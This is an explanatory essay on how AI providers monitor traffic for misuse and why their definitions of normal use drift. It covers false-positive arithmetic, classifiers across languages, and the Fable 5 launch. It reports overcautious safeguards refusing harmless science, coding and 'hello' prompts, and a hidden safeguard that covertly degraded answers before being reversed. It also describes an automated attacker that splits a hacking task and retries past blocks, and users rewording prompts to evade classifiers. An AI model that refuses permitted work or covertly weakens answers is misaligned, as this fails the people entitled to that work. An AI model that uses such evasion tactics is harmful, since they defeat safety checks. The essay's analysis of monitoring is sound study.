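# Keeping a definition of normal AI use current as legitimate use changes

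## What "normal use" means to a monitoring system and why it goes out of date

Companies that provide AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, record how customers use those models and search the records for abuse. A monitoring system needs a definition of ordinary, acceptable use so that it doesn't flag it. The definition may be a stored collection of accepted examples, or it may be implicit in the data used to train a classifier. In both cases it is based on past use, while people keep finding new legitimate uses for AI models. A system built on last year's traffic can wrongly flag requests from a profession that has just started using the models, or requests in a language few customers used to write in. Updating the definition fixes this, but misuse that has become common enough can then be included as normal.

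### How a provider watches its traffic

Monitoring systems work from records of use. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default for customers who use its models through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. These logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Account details, usage statistics and billing information are a separate category of data. A provider can use records like these to work out what a request was about, how long it was, how fast requests came in and which tools the model used.

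Providers keep the records for weeks because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Similarly, a thief using a bank's stolen credentials may ask for nothing forbidden. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that such theft is hard to spot without watching traffic for "abnormal behavior". Since June 9, 2026, the company has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some organisations.

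Customers with confidential data dislike this, and the available compromises limit what a provider can learn. Under the scheme OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. They cannot open the flagged session to check whether it was a new kind of legitimate work unless the customer chooses to share it.

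The next step is scoring, which Microsoft describes in unusual detail for its Azure OpenAI Service. Classifiers first detect harmful content in prompts and outputs and rate its severity. A second component scores the customer's pattern of use, taking into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks intentional, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Another AI model may then review a sample of what these steps have flagged, and an employee may step in where the automated review is not confident enough. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Its classifiers are versions of Claude, each set up to detect one type of violation, and a further process summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole.

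A flag is a monitoring system's mark on a request, session or account that needs action or review. The consequences range from a barely noticeable delay to a ban. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists a pause in the response while further checks run, an error with a warning email, and the loss of an organisation's access if high-risk requests continue past a set time, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block one end user of a customer's product, but says it currently has no way to unblock that user's identifier, so a mistaken block is fairly serious. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer, warn the user or close the account. On its Fable models, Anthropic may instead use a fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request.

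### Unusual, prohibited and harmful

Use is unusual, or an anomaly, when it differs from the reference set, which is the stored examples or statistics of accepted use that the system compares new use against. Use is prohibited when it breaks a written rule, and harmful when it hurts someone or is likely to. People often confuse these categories, but none of them implies the others. A biologist who sets forty AI agents to work overnight may be the only customer doing so, yet break no rule. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice can come to harm through an ordinary conversation.

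The companies' help pages do not always separate unusual use from prohibited use. OpenAI lists "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" alongside spam and phishing as grounds for a warning, though it says on the same page that discussing a sensitive topic does not in itself lead to permanent closure. Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold because of "unusual activity", after which a member can request a review. Unusual activity is a fair reason to look at an account, but if access stops before anyone has looked, a customer whose use is merely unusual is treated much like one whose use is prohibited.

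Prohibited use can also look ordinary. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The technique, distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, but these accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so volume alone might not have made any single account stand out.

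A count of bans is a poor measure of harm. In *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but the grounds for a ban include breaches of its terms and regional policy. That total could include a student in an unsupported country who used Claude for homework.

A better procedure is to assess rule violations and potential harm separately. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when an automated system flags a ChatGPT conversation, trained staff read it in context and judge whether it violates policy, suggests that the user may carry out violence, needs closer review, or can be dismissed.

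A better score could not settle it either. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, compares anomaly detection with the closely related field of novelty detection. Researchers in anomaly detection tend to regard an unfamiliar input as an error, a fraud or an attack, while those in novelty detection welcome it as something to learn from. But when the unfamiliar input belongs to a new category, both fields are solving the same problem and evaluate their methods in the same way. People have to investigate a strange session to find out whether it is a threat or something to learn from.

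### Anomaly detectors and policy classifiers

The two main kinds of monitoring are older than the AI industry. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, wrote about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Some treated anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, while others looked for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable. Their equivalents in AI monitoring are the anomaly detector and the policy classifier, respectively.

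An anomaly detector learns only from normal use and scores how far new use departs from it. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common designs. In one, a neural network learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so the system uses the rebuilding error as the score and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. In the other, the network learns to predict the next event in a sequence, and the system raises an alarm when the event that occurs had a very low predicted probability. Applied to an AI coding assistant, a detector of this second kind might learn that sessions repeat a cycle of reading a file, editing it and running tests. It would then score a session with four hundred web searches in a row as highly abnormal, whatever the searches were for.

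This approach requires no examples of misuse, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. Han and colleagues even call anomaly detection immune to changes in abnormal behaviour. That claim is too strong, since an attacker who learns to imitate normal use will get through. But they also acknowledge that the detector's performance suffers more when normal behaviour changes, because it has learned only from normal behaviour.

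A policy classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise use that a written policy restricts. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic makes one. Staff write rules in ordinary language about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what is not, such as help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them.

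A policy classifier's definition of normal use can go out of date because the classifier learned where misuse ends from its harmless examples. If those examples include chemistry students but no one who runs an automated laboratory, the classifier has to judge the laboratory's requests by their resemblance to other examples, and they may well resemble the forbidden ones more than the homework. The classifier's threshold is also part of the definition, because it sets how much resemblance is too much. Anthropic's system in effect has two thresholds. A first stage that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. Since the first stage refuses nothing by itself, its threshold can allow more false positives, which are legitimate uses that a system flags.

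In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That rate is very low, but it is an average over whatever people happened to be doing that month, and the rate for a particular kind of work could be much higher. Suppose one new kind of work made up a thousandth of the harmless queries and the system refused a tenth of those. Those refusals would contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, even though the people doing that work would find the product close to unusable.

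Axelsson warned that designers of rule-based systems must avoid any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, including activity that does not yet exist when they write the rule. No one can follow this advice literally, but it shows that a fixed policy can go out of date when new kinds of benign activity appear.

The published evidence covers the two kinds of tool unevenly. AI companies mostly describe using policy classifiers for individual requests. They more often describe comparisons with a norm for accounts. Anthropic, for example, checks unusual spikes in an account's activity against typical usage. Han and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on network traffic, system logs and login records, so their measurements may not apply to AI use, although their definitions carry over easily enough.

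### What changes when normal use changes

Statisticians call the general problem concept drift. Let x stand for a session as the monitoring system records it, and y for its correct label, acceptable or misuse. The joint probability of sessions and labels splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of session occurs. P(y|x) is the probability that a given label is correct for a given kind of session. Concept drift is a change in either or both over time.

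A change in P(x) means people are doing different things, such as writing more in Swahili or handing more whole projects to AI agents. A change in P(y|x) means the correct judgement of a given behaviour has changed, even if people are doing the same things as before. For example, Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt an ordinary customer who analyses malicious software, but security professionals face fewer blocks if they pass a check of their identity and work under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A request that a classifier blocked in the morning may therefore be acceptable that afternoon if the company has gained approval in between.

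How to classify that change depends on what the system records. If x is only the text of the request, the same x now has a new label, so P(y|x) has changed. If x includes the customer's verified status, requests from verified customers are a new kind of session, so P(x) has changed. With enough traffic, a provider can detect a change in P(x), but it cannot learn from traffic alone that a practice has become acceptable. Someone has to decide that and update the system accordingly. OpenAI allows for such decisions by telling customers that its enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or with new models.

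Normality shift is concept drift within normal use. Han and colleagues define it by restricting the equation above to normal inputs. They exclude changes in P(x) alone, which they call virtual shift, because they say these do not make a model perform worse. That is true of a model that is equally accurate on every kind of input. But real monitoring systems are more accurate on some kinds of use than on others, so a change in the mix is enough to make them perform worse, as the calculation below shows. In practice, Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, does not exclude virtual shift either. Nobody can observe the true distributions, so OWAD compares the scores that a detector gives to old and new normal data, and those scores can change when either factor in the equation does.

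Drift also differs in its timing. It is sudden when a provider releases a coding agent and, a day later, thousands of sessions contain hundreds of tool calls each. Gradual drift might come from pharmacists who take up an AI model one shop at a time over two years, so that no week looks different from the one before. Drift can also recur, as when questions about how and where to vote multiply before an election and then drop off. During the 2024 US campaign, Anthropic added a banner that directed people with such questions to an authoritative source. A system that keeps only its most recent data will have no data from the last election when the next one arrives.

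An outdated definition of normal use causes both false positives and false negatives. The false positives are easier to notice because the people affected complain. False negatives can occur when the reference set still contains habits that legitimate users have dropped, because misuse that resembles those habits will pass as normal. Han and colleagues expect an undetected normality shift to produce large numbers of both errors.

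### How a shift in use multiplies false positives

When misuse is rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate matters a great deal. Axelsson introduced this argument with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

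Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, about twenty of which were traces of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop paying attention well before the share fell that low.

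The same arithmetic works for an AI provider. Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider handles 10 million sessions a day and one in 10,000 is misuse. The detector catches 90% of those 1,000 misuse sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary legitimate sessions. It also wrongly flags 5% of legitimate sessions in a new agentic use, in which the model works through a long task by itself using tools, because these sessions look more unusual. Over some months, the new use grows from 1% of legitimate sessions to 10%.

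| Per day | New use at 1% | New use at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse sessions caught | 900 | 900 |
| False positives from ordinary use | about 49,500 | about 45,000 |
| False positives from the new use | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| All false positives | about 54,500 | about 95,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1.6% | about 0.9% |

The detector is unchanged. It catches as much misuse as before and has the same error rate on each kind of session. False positives have risen by about three quarters solely because P(x) has changed, and each further percentage point of agentic use adds some 4,500 false positives a day. If each flag took one minute to review and reviewers worked eight hours without a break, the provider would have needed about 115 reviewers at the start and would need about 200 now. Agentic users now receive more than half of the false positives, although they make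 up only a tenth of the legitimate traffic.

The example assumes that misuse stays at one session in 10,000. If the new tools attracted more misuse, a larger share of the flags would be correct. A person doesn't have to review every flag, since a second automated stage can clear many of them, as it does at Anthropic and Microsoft. The provider could also raise the detector's threshold for everyone. That would reduce false positives, but the detector would miss some of the 900 sessions it now catches because, as Axelsson pointed out, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are linked.

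Updating the definition of normal use is the more direct remedy. If the detector then flagged agentic sessions no more often than any others, false positives would fall to about 50,000 a day, and agentic users would be ten times less likely to be falsely flagged. This would undo the damage from the shift, but the flags still wouldn't be trustworthy. Misuse is so rare that only about 1.8% of them would be correct.

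Growth in a new use raises false positives by a larger proportion when the detector is more accurate. Suppose the provider had already reduced its error rate on ordinary use to 0.05%, but the rate on the new use was still 5%. With the new use at 1% of sessions, there would be about 9,900 false positives a day, and 8.3% of flags would be correct. At 10% of sessions, there would be about 54,500 false positives a day, more than five times as many, and the share of correct flags would fall back to 1.6%. More than nine in ten of those 54,500 would affect people doing the new kind of work.

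## How new legitimate uses come to be flagged

The calculation above assumed that a detector wrongly flags agentic sessions ten times as often as ordinary ones. The numbers were hypothetical, but some gap is likely. People can also be wrongly flagged more often if they write in a language that few customers used before, or if their work involves the same vocabulary that attackers use. In each case, the monitoring system relies on a signal that used to separate misuse from ordinary use reasonably well, but a new group of legitimate users now triggers it.

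*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a small policy classifier that anyone can download, distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a safe request that lies close to a forbidden one, such as a question about chemical decontamination. A baseline false positive is an ordinary request that isn't close to anything forbidden but has a surface feature the classifier associates with harm, such as odd formatting or an aggressive tone. More everyday examples in the training data help with baseline false positives but do little for boundary ones, because safe requests near the boundary share their wording with forbidden requests.

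### Long runs by agents

At each step of a task, an AI agent calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. One person can start several agents at once and leave them running. In a provider's logs, this work appears as requests that arrive quickly and regularly, at any hour, in parallel sessions with similar wording. When most customers typed their own messages, this pattern usually came from a script, and providers had good reason to suspect it. Providers describe these account-level signals only in outline, so outsiders can't easily judge how often they wrongly flag agent use.

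When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. That claim doesn't show how long customers let it run, but the launch post also gives some examples of actual work. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, spent over a week on largely autonomous genomics research. A reference set built from chat sessions would contain no examples similar to these.

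Anthropic's own tests show how much an attack can resemble this sort of work. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes an automated attacker, itself an AI agent, that has up to 400 turns to make Fable complete a short hacking task. It splits the task into small pieces, and when a safeguard blocks it, it returns to an earlier point and tries again. A programmer's agent works in much the same way on a stubborn bug. The content should distinguish the two, but that may take a while. On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested the safeguards, found that they didn't react only to risky keywords but detected the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. Providers need this to stop a patient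 attacker, but a long legitimate run also gives the classifier more pieces to put together.

Length can cause false positives even if nothing in the run is suspicious. Many classifiers can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes a sliding window for longer inputs, mainly for checks that run after the fact. The system cuts the input into overlapping windows, classifies each one separately and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless window with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of wrongly flagging an input with k windows is

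1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose f, the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a single window, is one in 1,000. If windows are 4,096 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text) and advance by 2,048 tokens at a time, an input of 10,000 tokens has four windows and a 0.4% chance of a false flag. An input of 100,000 tokens has 48 windows and a 4.7% chance. At a million tokens, which a long agent run can reach, the chance is about 39%. These figures treat mistakes as independent, but real mistakes aren't, since one part of a project tends to look like the next. Most long runs would therefore have a lower chance of a false flag, while a run on a topic the classifier tends to misjudge would be flagged repeatedly.

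Agents also read far more text than their users write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. This seems to have caused serious problems for some programmers. *False Positives*, a July 2026 report by the news site it-daily, describes trouble with projects in the programming languages C, C++ and Rust whose files contain words such as "unsafe", "vulnerable" or "hook". In Rust, "unsafe" is a keyword that marks code in which the compiler permits some risky memory operations, and a hook is a place where programmers can attach their own code. In one case, a scan of source code for unused lines went ahead only after a switch to an older model. The report describes individual cases but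 does not estimate how often these problems occur.

A false positive is also more disruptive in an unattended run. Anthropic's API refuses flagged requests by default, so an overnight job may stop. In the Claude apps, the conversation moves to a less capable model until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may cause another fallback.

The best available figure on long tasks comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of lengthy agentic work with checkable outcomes. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The safeguards labelled science questions "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to an older model partway through, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the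 answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the older model answered some or all of the questions. The two groups contain different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. The flagged tasks were scientific as well as long, so the 35% figure doesn't show how much length contributed to the refusals.

### Languages and dialects

A classifier trained on little harmless text in some language can come to treat the language itself as a warning sign. This happened with an early version of HaloGuard, because its developers had translated only the harmful half of their English training examples. Most of the non-Latin text in the training data was therefore harmful, so the classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless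 examples into 46 languages too. Their test results for the two released versions show that this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged, small version | Safe prompts flagged, larger version | Harmful prompts missed, small version | Harmful prompts missed, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
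| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

The absolute levels don't reliably indicate rates for everyday traffic. On a different set of English benchmarks, the small version flagged only 4.3% of safe prompts. The comparison between languages is more informative. European languages did better than English, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean did about as well as English. In the two worst groups, the classifier flagged more than half of the safe prompts and also missed more of the harmful ones. A higher threshold would reduce false positives in those groups but let even more misuse through.

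The two worst rates, for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, probably describe only Hindi and Thai. The small version's overall false positive rate of 23.9% matches the average of the group rates when each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set in 17 languages. This suggests the results come from that test set, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. The results have no row for African languages, although the developers trained the classifier on seven of them.

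*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the bad results to thin safety data, because only 28.7% of the Indic training examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones were harmful, compared with 45.4% of the English ones. This explanation doesn't fit the paper's own figures, since the harmful share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and for the European group, at 26.7%. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap either, since each Indic language supplied about 1.3% of the examples on average, the same as each European one. The cause could be the quality of the machine translation or the underlying model's command of Hindi and Thai. The developers doubt that ability is the cause because the gap persisted in a version five times larger, but that version is still small, at four billion parameters.

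Dialects and informal speech are also difficult because AI models tend to translate slang into clean, formal prose, so a classifier trained on translations may never see how people actually write. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to keep the tone of the original, but they also asked for Hindi only in its own script and not in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. They acknowledge that their data only partly covers mixed-language prompts. The translations were also hard to check. In a trial with Amharic, an AI verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate.

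A classifier can have a low false positive rate in many languages simply because it flags hardly anything. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing classifiers on questions generated from regional AI rules in 13 language settings, without translation. On the simplest questions, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost none of the safe ones, but it caught only 1% of the unsafe ones. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 46% of the safe questions and 46% of the unsafe ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The most accurate of the 11, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, received the relevant rule along with each question. It caught 94% of the unsafe questions and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. These rates are pooled across all the languages, which do not include Hindi or Thai. The test is also hard for general-purpose tools because regional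 regulations forbid things that such tools do not look for.

Results differ for AI models that refuse requests themselves, without a separate classifier. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and six African languages. However, the share of incoherent or irrelevant answers was higher in the African languages. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It also cites a finding that Chinese-made models refused more questions about China's politics in Chinese than in English, so the effect of a language can depend on the topic.

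A model that understands a language poorly may not recognise words it would have flagged in English. This would also explain why safeguards often miss more harm in other languages, which *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) treats as established by earlier tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm. An influx of users writing in a new language could therefore raise false positives, false negatives or both, and a provider has to measure each language to find out.

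Companies rarely publish separate figures for each language. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on harmless but sensitive prompts in seven languages, including Hindi, and reported one combined refusal rate, 0.49% on Claude.ai. If the seven sets were the same size and every refusal were in one language, the rate in that language would be about 3.4%. That is far below HaloGuard's rate for Hindi, although Anthropic's test counted only refusals, not all flags.

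### Professions that share a vocabulary with misuse

Security staff, biologists and AI safety researchers mostly get boundary false positives, where a legitimate request resembles a harmful one. A defender asks how an attack works so they can stop it, and a vaccine researcher asks how a virus enters a cell. The classifier may have only the topic and wording as evidence of intent, and both are weak evidence in these cases.

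HaloGuard's developers tried to solve this by generating a harmless twin for each harmful example. The twin covers the same topic and shares as much vocabulary as possible, but has a legitimate purpose. The purposes come from a fixed list of nine, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones, and a twin may not contain operational detail. This scheme suits historians and journalists well but suits penetration testers badly, because companies pay them to break into the companies' own systems and most of that job is operational detail. HaloGuard's rules do list authorised testing as legitimate, but a classifier can't learn what that testing looks like from examples without operational detail. The list may also omit professions that nobody thought of when writing it.

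Anthropic faced this problem on a much larger scale with Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. The model belongs to the Mythos class, which Anthropic had kept from the general public because models in that class are skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. For general release, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

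Anthropic deliberately made its biology restrictions broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because of a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps people design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Most requests about biology and chemistry would therefore fall back to Opus for now.

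Complaints about flagged harmless prompts began almost as soon as Fable launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a trial the day after the launch in which the question "What is protein?" caused a fallback, though the model soon answered it normally. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files, and a post by Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, saying that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Such reports show that the mistakes happened but not how common they were, since people whose requests went through had no reason to post. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little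 too trigger-happy for launch".

### The hidden safeguard and its removal

A fourth safeguard caused more anger than the other three. It covered work on developing frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and at first it didn't notify users when it was active. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer, for instance by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company disclosed this in the 319-page system card. It explained that it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

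*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a backlash within hours, including from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. On June 10 Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see a notice, as with flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

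Anthropic had a reasonable argument for hiding the safeguard, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a notice appears after each flagged request, an attacker can keep changing the wording until the notice no longer appears. To withstand this probing, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests that resemble the forbidden ones, including more legitimate work. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because it gives the attacker no such feedback. Anthropic therefore warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

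thezvi accepted that reasoning but thought the hidden version much worse. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a far larger number of customers could never be sure that a poor answer about machine learning was just a poor answer. A visible fallback in ten times as many cases would do less damage, especially as Opus 4.8 was a good model. There is another point in favour of visibility. A user who doesn't know about a false positive can't report it, so Anthropic would have had difficulty finding out which legitimate researchers it was hampering.

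Visible flagging can also distort the provider's data, because users may change their wording to avoid it. One user wrote that Fable helped with interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as long as they wrote "for safety reasons" every few words and never said "improve". Another reported removing all mention of adversaries and red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test it. thezvi presumed that they were mostly joking. But if many researchers did this in earnest, the provider's records would no longer show how AI safety researchers normally write.

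It is unclear how much visibility raised false positives. Anthropic gave no figure with its warning, and other changes soon followed. On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

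According to the same post, many of these flags are intentional. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This safety margin means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier still doesn't reach dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Programmers got more false positives because of the Amazon technique, a bypass that in Anthropic's view had reached only borderline defensive work. Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

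By August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. The company still doesn't recommend its Fable models for professional biology research, but it lists biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Both can be true if Anthropic counts a flag as correct whenever the request falls under its rule, and the rule covers a large fraction of the questions it considers dual-use in areas such as virology and drug design. A drug designer's legitimate request that falls back would then not count as a false positive.

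### What an average flag rate conceals

The figure of fewer than 5% of sessions includes correct flags as well as mistakes. Like the refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is an average, and the rate for a small group can be much higher. If a group g accounts for a share s of all sessions and has a flag rate f, the overall rate F is the sum of s × f over all groups. So the only limit that F places on one group is

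f ≤ F / s

With F at 5%, any group that makes up less than 5% of sessions could have every one of its sessions flagged.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several independent evaluators of Fable 5, which show this sort of concentration. On a general index of ten tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus, and most of those were science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It also scored the model both with Opus's answers to the refused questions and with every refusal counted as a failure. The choice barely changed the score on its overall index (75.14% against 74.92%), but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, so at least 37.6% of those questions must have set off a safeguard. These results don't estimate what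 customers experienced, because benchmarks contain far more difficult science than ordinary traffic does, but they show that a general average can be a poor guide to one field.

Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so it would not have been rare for those organisations. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, it would have weakened roughly 30% or more of the answers they received. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that train language models are likely to be heavy users.

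Measuring the rate separately for each segment of traffic would expose such differences if the provider had chosen the right segments. Biology and cybersecurity were easy to choose in June 2026, because Anthropic had built classifiers for them. Some of the people who filed bug reports would have been harder to anticipate. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, one wanted help with the résumé of an application security architect, and another wanted to use Fable on management software for laboratories that do no research.

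## Detecting that usage has shifted

Complaints about false positives arrive late and come only from people who take the time to write, so a provider needs its own way to detect changes in traffic if it is to keep its definition of normal use current. Some statistical methods compare an old sample of use with a new one. Others monitor a stream of measurements and send an alert when it differs from past measurements. Both depend heavily on what the provider chooses to measure.

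### What a provider can compare

The simplest measure is category shares, the proportion of sessions in each topic, language or type of task. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft tracks these for the AI assistant in its office software. A language model labels each session on 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and subject, and ordinary software records four more, such as language and word count. Only the labels leave the protected environment, so staff can follow daily totals without reading anyone's prompts.

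Microsoft uses these totals to make its test data realistic rather than to catch misuse, but they would also reveal a change in use. Its older test requests for creating spreadsheets poorly matched a week of real traffic in April 2026, scoring 0.284 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling. Staff had assembled those requests to cover the product's functions, so some of the gap does not reflect a change in use.

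Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) measured drift in a sample of Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. Simple information lookup fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. A monitoring system that compared each account with its own past would have detected little of this shift, because new accounts have no history to compare against.

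Category shares can miss a use that has no category. If Microsoft's list has no entry for laboratory automation, those sessions may be counted as programming, and the shares will hardly change. Rare categories can also be mislabelled as common ones. When Levit and colleagues generated artificial requests from labels and then labelled those requests, curiosity and uncertainty tended to be relabelled as "neutral". Anthropic's Clio avoids part of this problem by grouping conversations by similarity instead of using a fixed list.

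Text embeddings don't need a list either. An embedding represents a text as a series of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Their main measure, MAUVE, scores the overlap between two sets of embeddings, with 1 for complete overlap. Random samples scored 0.96 on average, samples from different periods 0.54, and samples from different places 0.05. The overlap shrank as the time between samples grew, and later prompts tended to be longer and more specific about format.

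WildChat probably exaggerates how much ordinary use drifts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains too many heavy users and that a large fraction of its prompts are templated and look like software calling a model. A few scripts that send many prompts could account for much of the difference between two cities.

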